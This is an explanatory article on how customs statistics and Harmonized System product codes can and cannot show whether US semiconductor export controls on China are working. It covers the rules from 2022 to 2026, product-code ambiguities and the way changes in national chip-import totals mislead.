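# Reading customs statistics to judge whether semiconductor export controls are working

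## What the chip controls restrict and what customs records contain

Semiconductor export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain chips, chipmaking machines, or related software and know-how to certain countries or buyers. The United States was already applying them to particular Chinese buyers by 2015, when it restricted sales to the National University of Defense Technology over its part in China's supercomputing programmes. Since October 2022 it has applied them much more broadly, to China as a whole. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the main makers of chipmaking equipment outside America, have aligned some of their own rules with the American ones. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated purpose of the US controls is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to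 produce them, and to curtail the computing and AI applications that depend on them.

Customs statistics are the monthly tables that governments compile from the forms traders file when goods cross a border. Because they are public and frequent, people on every side of the argument over the controls cite them. One side cites a fall in China's chip imports, and the other cites a rise. Interpreting these figures properly takes some knowledge of both the export rules and the customs forms, which have less in common than one might expect.

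### The sequence of restrictions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the chip controls. One of its older tools is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions to which sellers may not send certain goods without a licence. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, in May 2019, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020. Other Chinese buyers could still buy most of the same goods.

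The approach changed in late August 2022, when the government sent Nvidia and AMD, the two leading American designers of AI chips, notices that some of their shipments to China would now need licences, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted at the time. A general rule followed on 7 October. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, lists controls on high-performance chips and the computers that contain them, on goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, on equipment for advanced chip factories, and on the help that American citizens and companies may give such factories. The equipment controls took effect the same day, those on American personnel on 12 October, and those on chips on 21 October. In any monthly series, the October 2022 figures therefore cover days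 both before and after the controls took effect, while for Nvidia's best products the change came in August.

The chips at issue are AI accelerators, which are built for heavy parallel arithmetic. Nvidia's A100 and H100 were the main ones in 2022. The October rule restricted an accelerator only if it reached thresholds for both processing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China that stayed below the data exchange threshold. The A800 was an A100 with its chip-to-chip link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similar modification of the H100. Both kept nearly all of the original's arithmetic power for AI work.

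BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the new rule dropped the data-exchange test and controlled any chip that exceeded either of two limits. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The second limit is on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. This limit stops designers from splitting one restricted chip into several small permitted ones. Sellers of chips just below the limits had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

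Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 with a TPP of just under 2,400, roughly 15 percent of the H100's. But the H20 kept fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference, or running a finished AI model to answer users. It was therefore much better at inference than its TPP suggests.

The next controls covered high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Every leading accelerator needs it, including Huawei's Ascend series. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced these controls on 2 December 2024, along with controls on more types of chipmaking equipment, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. A companion rule added 140 names to the Entity List, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

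On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. According to Nvidia's filing, as quoted by TipRanks, the requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that matches its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. A chip with modest computing power could therefore now fall under the rules for its memory alone. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters) reports that the requirement also applied to AMD's equivalent, the MI308. Nvidia (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement arrived. It could not ship another $2.5 billion in the less than three weeks that remained, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

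The US government then reversed its policy, and by August 2025 it was approving H20 sales on condition that it received 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia later reported only about $60 million of H20 revenue under those licences. Beijing had meanwhile raised security concerns about the chip.

Since 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, a stronger relative of the H100. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A seller may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test samples from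 each shipment in the United States before export. BIS issued a licence for small amounts of H200s in February, but Nvidia had earned no revenue from it by the time of its annual report, and in August 2026 it was still assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the following quarter.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, sellers need licences to send AI accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American-owned company. To cover rented computing, the rule also requires a licence if sellers know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under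 a US arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that Chinese firms could rent access abroad to chips they could not import.

Within days, Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) called the suspension temporary. Any effect on trade statistics will first appear in the figures for late November and December.

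The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted the world's countries into three tiers for chip licensing. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 changes formally removed most of it.

### How the rules pick out goods

The rules sort transactions by the chip's performance, the process used to make it, what the goods are for, and who is buying. Performance is the easiest to grasp because total processing performance (TPP), performance density and memory bandwidth are properties of the chip itself, while the other criteria mostly are not.

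Chip manufacturing processes are grouped into generations called nodes, named in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. The October 2022 rule treats a Chinese factory as advanced if it makes logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage (NAND) with 128 layers or more. A mature node is roughly 28 nanometres or larger. eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* reproduces an American regulation, written for chip subsidies rather than export control, that defines "legacy" logic the same way. That regulation puts the memory boundaries where the October rule does and excludes any chip with three-dimensional transistors or advanced three-dimensional packaging. A 22-nanometre logic chip with flat transistors is therefore neither advanced under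 the October rule nor legacy under the subsidy regulation.

Washington also sees risks in some mature-node chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that advanced packaging can combine several of them into something more powerful. It also says that Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker, reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside the October 2022 limits.

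End use matters most for chipmaking equipment, because many machines can serve either a mature or an advanced production line. A machine whose specifications don't require a licence may still need one if the seller knows it will go to an advanced factory. BIS said in 2022 that it would presume denial of licence applications for advanced factories with Chinese owners and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. The same model of etching machine could therefore go lawfully to one plant in Shanghai and unlawfully to another.

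The Entity List restricts buyers by name, and since October 2023 the chip rules have also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it takes delivery. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), dated 31 May, repeated this for exporters who had come to doubt it. A server sent to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence long before November 2026, but one sent to a Singaporean firm did not, at least after BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule.

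The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made outside the United States. Without it they would reach few chips, because Nvidia designs its accelerators in California but factories in Taiwan make them, and many never enter American territory. The rule places a foreign-made item under American export law when two conditions hold. The item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant that depends on such technology, software or equipment, and it must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule names. Practically every advanced chip meets the first condition, because practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020. The October 2022 package applied it to advanced computing chips, to supercomputers and to 28 Chinese entities already on the Entity List, and the December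 2024 package applied it to chipmaking equipment. The November 2026 rule keeps the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for advanced computing.

An accelerator shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai is subject to American law but does not appear in American export statistics. The January 2026 policy changes this for the chips it covers, because it applies only to exports from the United States and requires testing there. H200s sold to China under the policy would enter the United States and incur a 25 percent tariff, introduced alongside the policy, before being re-exported. American exports to China would rise by the chips' full value, even though the chips still came from Taiwan.

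### From a crate to a line in a table

Suppose a Taiwanese firm sends a crate of H20 chips to a distributor in Shanghai in the spring of 2024, a lawful sale at the time. The firm or its agent files an export declaration with Taiwan's customs service, and the distributor files an import declaration with China's. Each form lists the names of the parties, a description of the goods, their product code, quantity, weight and value, and the country they are going to or coming from.

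The code comes from the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly all trading countries use. The first six digits of an HS code mean the same everywhere. Each country adds further digits, and China's published tables generally have eight digits, while American ones have ten. The codes classify goods by what they are and what they do, not by TPP or node, and it is easy to misjudge which codes cover AI hardware. In January 2026, the American government wanted a new tariff to apply to the H200 and AMD's MI325X and little else. According to Wilson Sonsini, three product codes were not enough to do this, so the proclamation also had to specify narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth.

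Exporting countries usually value goods at the port of departure, excluding onward freight and insurance, while China and most others include those costs in the value of imports. The export and import declarations for our crate therefore differ slightly in value even when both are accurate. In the country field, the exporter enters the last destination it knows of, while the importer usually enters the country where the goods were made. For an H20, that is Taiwan, even if the crate came through Hong Kong or the seller is in California. Customs statistics list Hong Kong separately from China, although American export controls treat it as part of China.

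The customs service adds up all declarations that share a product code, partner country and month, and publishes the totals. Each published line gives the month, code, country, quantity and value, but not company names, model numbers or product descriptions. Dividing the value by the quantity gives the unit value, which is the average price of everything in that line.

American exporters report shipments through the Automated Export System, which has fields for the goods' export-control classification and licence. Officials can therefore see which shipments went out under the chip rules. The Census Bureau leaves these fields out of the trade statistics it publishes, so researchers outside government cannot use them.

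The other relevant publishers are China's General Administration of Customs, the Korea Customs Service, and Taiwan's finance ministry and customs administration. Most of their detailed tables appear within weeks of the month's end, and Korea also publishes partial totals during the month. The UN Comtrade database compiles national authorities' reports under the common six-digit codes, which makes countries comparable but loses the finer national detail. It has no tables reported by Taiwan, whose trade appears mostly in other countries' reports as "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". This gap is a problem for a study of AI accelerators.

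Customs records do not show every way Chinese companies get access to chips. A Chinese company that rents accelerators in a Malaysian data centre imports no goods, and neither does one that buys chips from a factory in China. Smuggled chips are either missing from the records or listed under a false code or destination.

Company accounts don't fill these gaps, because they can record sales by where customers are invoiced rather than where the goods are shipped. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue from customers that invoice in Singapore had risen 80 percent in a year to $10.1 billion. Nvidia said that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere", and that US-based customers accounted for 99 percent of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there. Customs records would therefore attribute hardly any of that trade to Singapore.

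### What "working" can mean

People who say the controls are working, or failing, may mean any of three things, and customs records provide much more evidence about some of them than others.

They may mean that fewer controlled goods reach China. Of the three meanings, this is the closest to what customs offices count. In principle, customs records could show whether it has happened, provided that the code separates controlled goods from the rest and traders declare the true goods and destination. Even then, a fall in imports counts in the controls' favour only if the controls caused it. The H20 shows the difficulty. Washington stopped sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in August, yet Nvidia then sold almost none, at a time when Beijing was warning about the chip. A monthly series would show the same low figure for the American ban and for the Chinese reluctance that followed.

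The timing of imports can also mislead. Rules take months to write, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the delay may alert buyers, who can then stockpile before the restriction takes effect. Terms that China's antitrust regulator set in 2020 even require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. When buyers stockpile, imports jump before a rule and slump after it, so comparing the two periods overstates the rule's effect.

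Or they may mean that the chips that do arrive are less capable than those China would otherwise have bought. Customs offices do not record capability. The nearest measure in the tables is the unit value, which is a loose guide because buyers also pay for scarcity. The A800 was an A100 with a slower link, so replacing one with the other would change neither the customs code nor the number of pieces. Capability also depends on more than one measure. The H20 had a fraction of the H100's TPP but matched its memory speed, so a buyer who wanted to train a large model would rank the two chips differently from one who wanted to run it. Customs offices could in theory ask importers to declare TPP and memory bandwidth, as the American tariff now in effect does, but none publishes these figures in ordinary trade tables.

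The controls are working in the sense that matters most to policy if China's AI and chipmaking have advanced more slowly than they would have without them. Customs records cannot establish this, however detailed they are, because they cannot show what would have happened without the controls. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, built a language model with H800s, which were legal imports when Nvidia designed them, but customs data cannot show what the same engineers would have done with H100s. The records also miss much of the relevant activity, which takes place in Chinese factories and laboratories or in rented data centres abroad. Trade data can at most provide one input to an estimate of the controls' effect.

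It is unclear whether a fall in accelerator imports means the controls are working. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives to American chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that others say looser rules would fill gaps in what China can make for itself. If Huang is right, accelerator imports could collapse while Chinese chipmaking advances faster, and one side would be citing an early sign of failure as proof that the controls work.

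## What product codes can and cannot tell apart

The Harmonized System (HS) has no code for AI accelerators. An analyst who wants to know how many reached China has to choose the codes they are probably declared under, then estimate their share of the trade under each code. A mistake at either step can make a fall in accelerator imports look like a rise.

The first four digits of an HS code form a heading, and the first six form a subheading. Integrated circuits, the formal name for chips, have heading 8542. Computers have 8471, computer parts 8473, and chipmaking equipment 8486. These are the subheadings that come up most often in arguments over the controls:

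| HS code | What it covers | Goods the controls target | What shares the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare accelerators | Processors for phones, laptops and cars |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips | High-bandwidth memory | Ordinary memory for phones and laptops |
| 8542.39 | Other integrated circuits | Any controlled chip that customs does not treat as a processor, memory or amplifier | Power-management chips and much else |
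| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | AI servers and racks | Ordinary servers, small motherboards with a processor attached |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Baseboards that carry several accelerators | Video capture cards |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards | Desktop motherboards, gaming graphics cards |
| 8486.20 | Machines for making chips and other semiconductor devices | Machines bound for advanced factories | Machines bound for mature-node factories |

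### Chips and the machines that make them

Code 8542.31 covers processors "whether or not combined with memories" or with several other kinds of circuit, according to the official wording reproduced in Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*. An accelerator therefore stays in the processor code after a factory packages it with high-bandwidth memory. A stack of that memory shipped from Korea to Taiwan for packaging is counted under 8542.32, but when the finished package leaves Taiwan, the memory's value is included in the processor's value under 8542.31.

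Customs code 8542.39, for "other" integrated circuits, covers a lot of trade. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, compared chip exports to China from January 2018 to September 2023. American exports were mainly processors and Korean exports mainly memory, while Taiwan's largest category was "other" circuits. Taiwan makes Nvidia's accelerators, and an analyst who looked for them only under processors would leave out the largest category of Taiwan's chip exports to China.

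None of these codes separates controlled from uncontrolled goods. Hayakawa notes, for example, that Huawei's suppliers could get licences for products that supported 4G telecoms equipment but not 5G, although both could share a code. Hayakawa therefore had to treat everything in 8542 and 8486.20 as restricted when estimating the effect of the controls, which makes the estimate too small.

The problem is worse for chipmaking machines. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, come only from the Netherlands, and none may go to China. The Dutch government also restricts some older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and Japan restricts 23 items used in lithography, film deposition, wafer cleaning and other steps. All of this equipment can fall under 8486.20, along with unrestricted machines. A finer code could distinguish types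 of lithography machine, but it could not identify machines that need a licence only because of the factory they are going to.

### One accelerator under several codes

Nvidia's *Export Regulations* lists an HS code and an export control classification for each of the company's products, but for information only and without any warranty that they are correct. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia puts its DGX and HGX servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. An H100 mounted on a board is therefore a computer part under 8473.30, while a bare H100 chip is a processor under 8542.31. H20s shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai could have appeared under either code, depending on how far they had been assembled.

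Customs authorities sometimes disagree with importers, and with their own earlier decisions, about which code applies. In the autumn of 2021 a cryptocurrency company, Atlas Power, brought Nvidia CMP 170HX boards into the United States from China. Each carried a GA100, the processor design on which the A100 is based. Atlas declared the boards under 8473.30.1180, an American ten-digit line for printed circuit assemblies that are computer parts, and the customs service accepted this. When Atlas sued for a refund of duties, the government argued that the boards belonged under 8543.90.68, a line for parts of miscellaneous electrical machines. The U.S. Court of International Trade rejected that argument in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), more than four years after the boards arrived. If the government had won, similar boards would have moved to a heading that hardly anyone searches for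 AI hardware.

The tariff line that Atlas used, 8473.30.1180, also covers ordinary desktop motherboards. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021) classified one under it. So even the ten-digit American figures do not separate a board built around an A100-class processor from a part for a home computer.

Complete machines have the same problem. The GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's largest AI systems, is a rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator. U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified the rack under 8471.50.0150 in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). Less than four months later, in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026), it gave the same ten-digit code to a small desktop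 motherboard with an AMD processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. The quantity column counts the rack and the motherboard as one unit each.

Some imports that look like AI hardware in the tables contain no accelerator. SambaNova, an American AI chip company, asked in 2022 how to classify the chassis of its accelerator system, which it was importing from China without the processors, memory or interface cards. In *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered that a working unit would qualify as a unit of a computer, but that the incomplete one was only a part. It chose 8473.30.5100 and rejected the circuit-board line SambaNova had proposed. A six-digit table counts both the empty chassis and a finished accelerator board under 8473.30.

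Two countries can also record the same shipment under different codes. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, Federal Reserve Board economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) added up trade between Taiwan and the United States in July 2025 under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. Both governments recorded about $13 billion. Most of it was under 8471.50 in the American figures, while in Taiwan's figures 8471.80 and 8473.30 were each larger than 8471.50. A researcher who used 8471.50 alone would have found a large gap between the two countries' records and might have suspected missing servers, when the two governments had only classified the goods differently.

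### The Federal Reserve note's definition

De Soyres and colleagues added three codes together and called the sum "AI-related" trade. Their examples are DGX servers under 8471.50, the HGX baseboards that hold and connect several accelerators under 8471.80, and GeForce RTX graphics cards under 8473.30. The sum is safer to use than any single code because it stays the same when people disagree over which of the three applies. They left out laptops (8471.30) and processors (8542.31), the latter because that code mixes AI chips with so many others.

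The Federal Reserve definition of AI-related goods is narrower than that of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which counts roughly 100 product lines, from raw silicon to servers. Under the WTO definition, these goods made up about 15 percent of world goods trade in the first half of 2025 and provided nearly half its growth. Under the Federal Reserve definition, they made up about 2 percent in 2025. Their trade was worth $272 billion in the first half of the year, 65 percent more than a year earlier. Either figure can appear in the press as "AI trade", so it helps to check which definition a writer is using.

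The narrower definition still includes many products that are not dedicated AI hardware. The card that de Soyres and colleagues use to illustrate 8473.30 is a gaming product, though people also use it for AI work. *Information for ruling 600014795* (2026), from Britain's tax and customs authority, HMRC, places a video capture card for broadcasters under 8471.80, the same code as the baseboards. The definition also excludes accelerators shipped as bare chips and all high-bandwidth memory shipped on its own. De Soyres and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be too high or too low for these reasons.

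Adding up every country's imports can also count the same accelerators twice. For the GB300 racks in the customs ruling, trays containing the GPUs go from Taiwan to Mexico under 8471.50. Workers there fit them into racks with cooling, power and networking equipment, and the racks go on to the United States, again under 8471.50. Each GPU is therefore in the import figures of both Mexico and the United States.

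China's imports under the three codes jumped early in 2025 and fell in the second quarter. De Soyres and colleagues think the jump probably came from buyers ordering ahead, and they link the fall to geopolitical tension and restrictions on high-tech exports. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 fits this timing well. But the codes cannot show how much of the fall was in H20s and how much was in ordinary servers and computer parts that Chinese buyers had bought early for fear of tariffs.

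### What national lines add

The extra digits that each country adds sometimes help a great deal. The United States has a line for bare GPUs, 8542.31.0040, in both its import and export schedules. But de Soyres and colleagues found that US imports under this line were far below what Nvidia's production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, would suggest. Their explanation is that most GPUs leave Asia already mounted on cards or inside servers. The line also includes gaming GPUs and excludes accelerators that are not GPUs, such as the chips Google designs for its own data centres.

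What a national line covers depends on who asked for it. In the United States, the federal 484(f) Committee creates ten-digit lines in response to requests. *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026), from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), lists the requests for the spring round. They covered products such as grapefruit, hospital scrubs and truck bed covers, but none named AI chips, boards or servers. One did concern the chip industry. As a result, since July 2026 American statistics have separated the round silicon wafers used to make chips from the rectangular ones used in solar cells, according to USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026). Before then, a boom in solar panels could have looked like a boom in chipmaking materials.

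A request for a separate line for accelerators might run into difficulty. USITC's *484(f) Committee* explains that the committee sometimes combines lines to avoid disclosing companies' business or to spare them paperwork. Researchers on the export controls would most like a monthly table of the value and number of accelerators by destination, but because Nvidia dominates accelerator sales, that table would come close to disclosing the company's own sales.

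The nearest American equivalent came from the January 2026 tariff on the H200 and MI325X. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* lists its three product codes as 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, the same three that the Federal Reserve economists chose. To be covered, a product must also be or contain a logic chip in one of two performance ranges. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives these as a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, or a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. Importers report such goods under both the ordinary code and a new heading, 9903.79.01, which appears in the tariff's annex as reproduced by GOMSA (2026).

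This customs heading, which exists only in the American tariff, does depend on a chip's performance, but it is much narrower than a line for AI accelerators. An H100 has enough processing power for the first range, but its memory is too slow. The chips in a GB300 rack are too powerful for either range. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) also exempts chips for data centres, research, repairs and various other uses inside the United States from the duty. These exemptions could make the heading more useful for studying the controls, because the chips that remain under it should be largely H200s and MI325Xs on their way to foreign buyers, including any that Washington has licensed for China.

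National lines are no help in comparing countries because each authority writes its own. The same last four digits can mean different things in the United States and South Korea, or mean nothing in one of them. A country's import and export schedules may also differ. In July 2026, for example, the American committee separated industrial gas turbines from other gas turbines in the export schedule only. Lines also change over time, which makes trends harder to follow. The committee replaced the old American line for wafers with four new ones, so anyone who tracks wafer imports over several years has to join the old and new series by hand. International comparisons therefore use the six-digit codes, which will not change until the next edition of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028. That edition has 428 new subheadings, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Classification Changes Accepted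 for Implementation in 2028*.

Often only less detailed data are available. When Tom's Hardware examined Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in 2025, it used four-digit codes, which group cheap laptops with AI servers. Controls on Russia avoid much of this problem because governments defined many of them by HS code.

### How a large cut can vanish in a total

Suppose the controls succeed in sharply reducing imports of controlled chips, but these chips make up only a small part of their code. The change in the code's total value is then

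change in total = −(s × c) + (1 − s) × g

where s is the controlled goods' share of the code before the rule, c is the proportion by which their imports fall, and g is the growth in everything else. If controlled chips were 10 percent of the code and fell by 80 percent, they would take 8 percentage points off the total. If the other 90 percent grew by 10 percent, it would add 9 points. The total would rise by 1 percent, and a newspaper could truthfully report that China's chip imports had increased despite the controls.

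The result depends heavily on the share. With the same 80 percent cut and the same 10 percent growth in the rest, the total would change as follows:

| Controlled share of the code | Change in the code's total |
|---|---|
| 5% | +5.5% |
| 10% | +1% |
| 25% | −12.5% |
| 50% | −35% |
| 90% | −71% |

Analysts usually face the reverse problem. They can see the change in the total, x, and want to know the cut, c. Rearranging the formula gives c = ((1 − s) × g − x) / s. When s is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. If the controlled share is 10 percent and the total rose by 1 percent, an analyst who believes the rest of the code grew by 10 percent will conclude that controlled imports fell by 80 percent. The estimate is 35 percent if the analyst assumes growth of 5 percent, and 8 percent if the analyst assumes 2 percent. Each point of error in g moves the answer by nine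 points. Few people can forecast China's demand for ordinary phone and car chips to within a point, so at this share analysts can learn almost nothing about the cut from the total. At a share of 50 percent, a point of error in g moves the answer by only one point.

Customs tables do not supply s either. An estimate has to come from company accounts or industry data, and it will go out of date quickly because prices and products change every year.

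The formula also ignores that the controls can themselves increase sales of uncontrolled goods. Nvidia made the H800 only because of the controls, yet its sales counted as growth in uncontrolled goods. Dilution can also lead readers to credit the controls for a fall in uncontrolled goods. If controlled imports stay flat and the rest of the code falls by 11 percent in a weak year for phones, the total falls by about 10 percent.

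### Chips inside other goods

Even a perfect code for chips would miss most of the chips that some countries import, because customs officers record a chip inside a phone under the code for phones. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates the value of these uncounted chips for the United States. Worldwide chip sales were $627 billion in 2024. Miller assumes that the United States uses chips roughly in line with its share of the world economy, about a quarter, or $156 billion. American factories produce about 10 percent of the world's chips, which Miller values at $68 billion, and recorded imports are only $40 billion. That leaves about $50 billion of net imports, which must have arrived inside phones, computers, cars and other goods.

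The $50 billion estimate is rough because it depends on the assumed American share of chip use. Each percentage point changes it by $6.3 billion, so a share of 20 percent would put hidden imports at about $17 billion, and a share of 30 percent would put them at about $80 billion. Other adjustments would raise the estimate. Miller points out that many recorded imports are American chips that were sent abroad for packaging and returned, so they are counted as both production and imports. The United States also exports chips to foreign users, including over $11 billion worth to China and Hong Kong in 2023, and the calculation does not subtract these from the supply available to Americans. A large amount of chip trade still seems to be hidden, even if the $50 billion figure is unreliable.

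China imports chips and exports many of them inside finished devices. Over half of Taiwan's chip exports go to China, according to Miller, and some of those chips end up in iPhones sold around the world. China's imports under heading 8542 therefore measure what its factories need, which is much more than Chinese users keep. If half of the chips China imports leave again inside devices, and foreign orders for those devices fall by 10 percent, China's chip imports will fall by 5 percent even though Chinese companies and consumers are buying as many chips as before.

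Moving an assembly line has a similar effect. When a manufacturer shifts work from China to Vietnam, its chip imports move too, so China's imports fall for reasons unrelated to export controls. Vietnam, where Samsung assembles many of its phones, imports $48 billion of chips a year, more than the United States. Packaging plants also complicate the figures, because a chip can enter China unpackaged, leave in its package, and count as chip trade both times.

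The Nvidia accelerator boards that Atlas Power bought in 2021 were exported from China with processors from Taiwan mounted on them. Chinese imports that year therefore included A100-class chips that ended up mining cryptocurrency in North America. To work out how many such chips stayed in China, a researcher would have to subtract exports from imports. But a processor imported under 8542.31 can be exported under 8473.30, which also covers desktop motherboards.

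## National totals that mix mature-node and advanced-node goods

Every month China's customs administration publishes how many integrated circuits the country imported and what they cost. A power-management chip worth a few cents and a bare AI accelerator worth thousands of dollars each count as one piece. The count fell steeply at the start of 2023 and rose steeply in 2024, and reporters linked both changes to U.S. export controls.

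### Chip imports in 2023 and 2024

China imported 26.5 percent fewer chips in January and February 2023 than in the same months of 2022. Gordon (2023), in *China’s chip imports drop over 25% in the first 2 months*, blamed tighter American controls and a persistent slump in chip sales, though the headline mentioned only the controls. From January to November 2024, imports rose 14.8 percent by count, to 501 billion chips, and 10.5 percent by value, to $349 billion. The Star's *Chip war*, a story from the South China Morning Post, attributed this to Chinese companies rushing to stockpile American chips before the restrictions that Washington announced on 2 December. Since the controls were used to explain both a fall and a rise in imports, a change in the total alone is not evidence that they caused it.

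The timing does not fit the 2023 explanation. Imports fell by 15.3 percent in 2022, the first annual decline since 2004, but the chip controls took effect only on 21 October of that year. If imports had stayed at their 2021 level until then, they would have had to fall by more than three quarters in the last ten weeks of the year to produce that annual figure. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, finds that American and European chip exports to China started falling in the second half of 2021, about a year before the controls.

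China's own chip exports give a rough estimate of how imports would have changed without the controls. The controls did not target those exports, but weak world demand for electronics would reduce both. Exports fell by 12 percent in 2022 and by 20.9 percent in the first two months of 2023. Imports fell by 3.3 points more than exports in 2022 and by 5.6 points more in early 2023. The gap grew by 2.3 points, so the October rule explains perhaps two points of the 26.5 percent fall in imports in early 2023. Two months is a short period, and some of the exported chips are foreign ones that Chinese plants only packaged. The comparison is still fairer than attributing the whole fall to the controls.

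Bonnet and colleagues found that American and European chip exports to the rest of the world held roughly steady while those to China fell, so part of the cause must have been particular to China rather than a worldwide slump. It could have been weak Chinese demand, the earlier restrictions on Huawei and other named buyers, or companies using up chips they had bought during the pandemic shortage. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell more noticeably after the autumn of 2022, and any effect of the accelerator controls should appear there, since Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips. But Taiwan supplied about 38 percent of all China's chip imports in 2024, and most of those must have been chips other than accelerators.

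The rise in China's chip imports in 2024 may reflect recovering demand for electronics rather than stockpiling. A recovery would raise imports, exports and output together. China's chip exports rose that year by 11.4 percent in number and 18.8 percent in value, and its chip output in the first ten months was 24.8 percent higher than a year earlier. Imports also started from a low level. Even if they had stayed flat in 2023 after falling in 2022, a 14.8 percent rise in 2024 would have left them about 3 percent below 2021.

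Some companies did stockpile. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a November 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Huawei, for instance, built up several years' supply of American chips before the US government closed the gaps in its rules. Stockpiling makes purchases jump before a rule and slump after it, but an eleven-month total for all chips cannot show either change.

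### A narrow rule in a broad total

The chips that Washington restricted are too few to noticeably change a count of pieces. A million accelerators would be about 0.0002 percent of the 501 billion chips that China imported in the first eleven months of 2024, a total about 65 billion higher than a year earlier. Whether the controls stopped every accelerator or none, the reported percentage increase would have been the same.

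Restricted chips matter more in the value figures because they are expensive, but the effect is still modest. When Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia had about $7.1 billion of them to sell that quarter, including those it could no longer ship. China's chip imports had averaged about $95 billion a quarter in 2024. Losing every H20 would therefore have reduced the value of those imports by about 7 percent, or by less if many of the chips arrived mounted on boards, which customs officers record as computer parts. A good or bad year for phones and laptops can easily change the total by as much.

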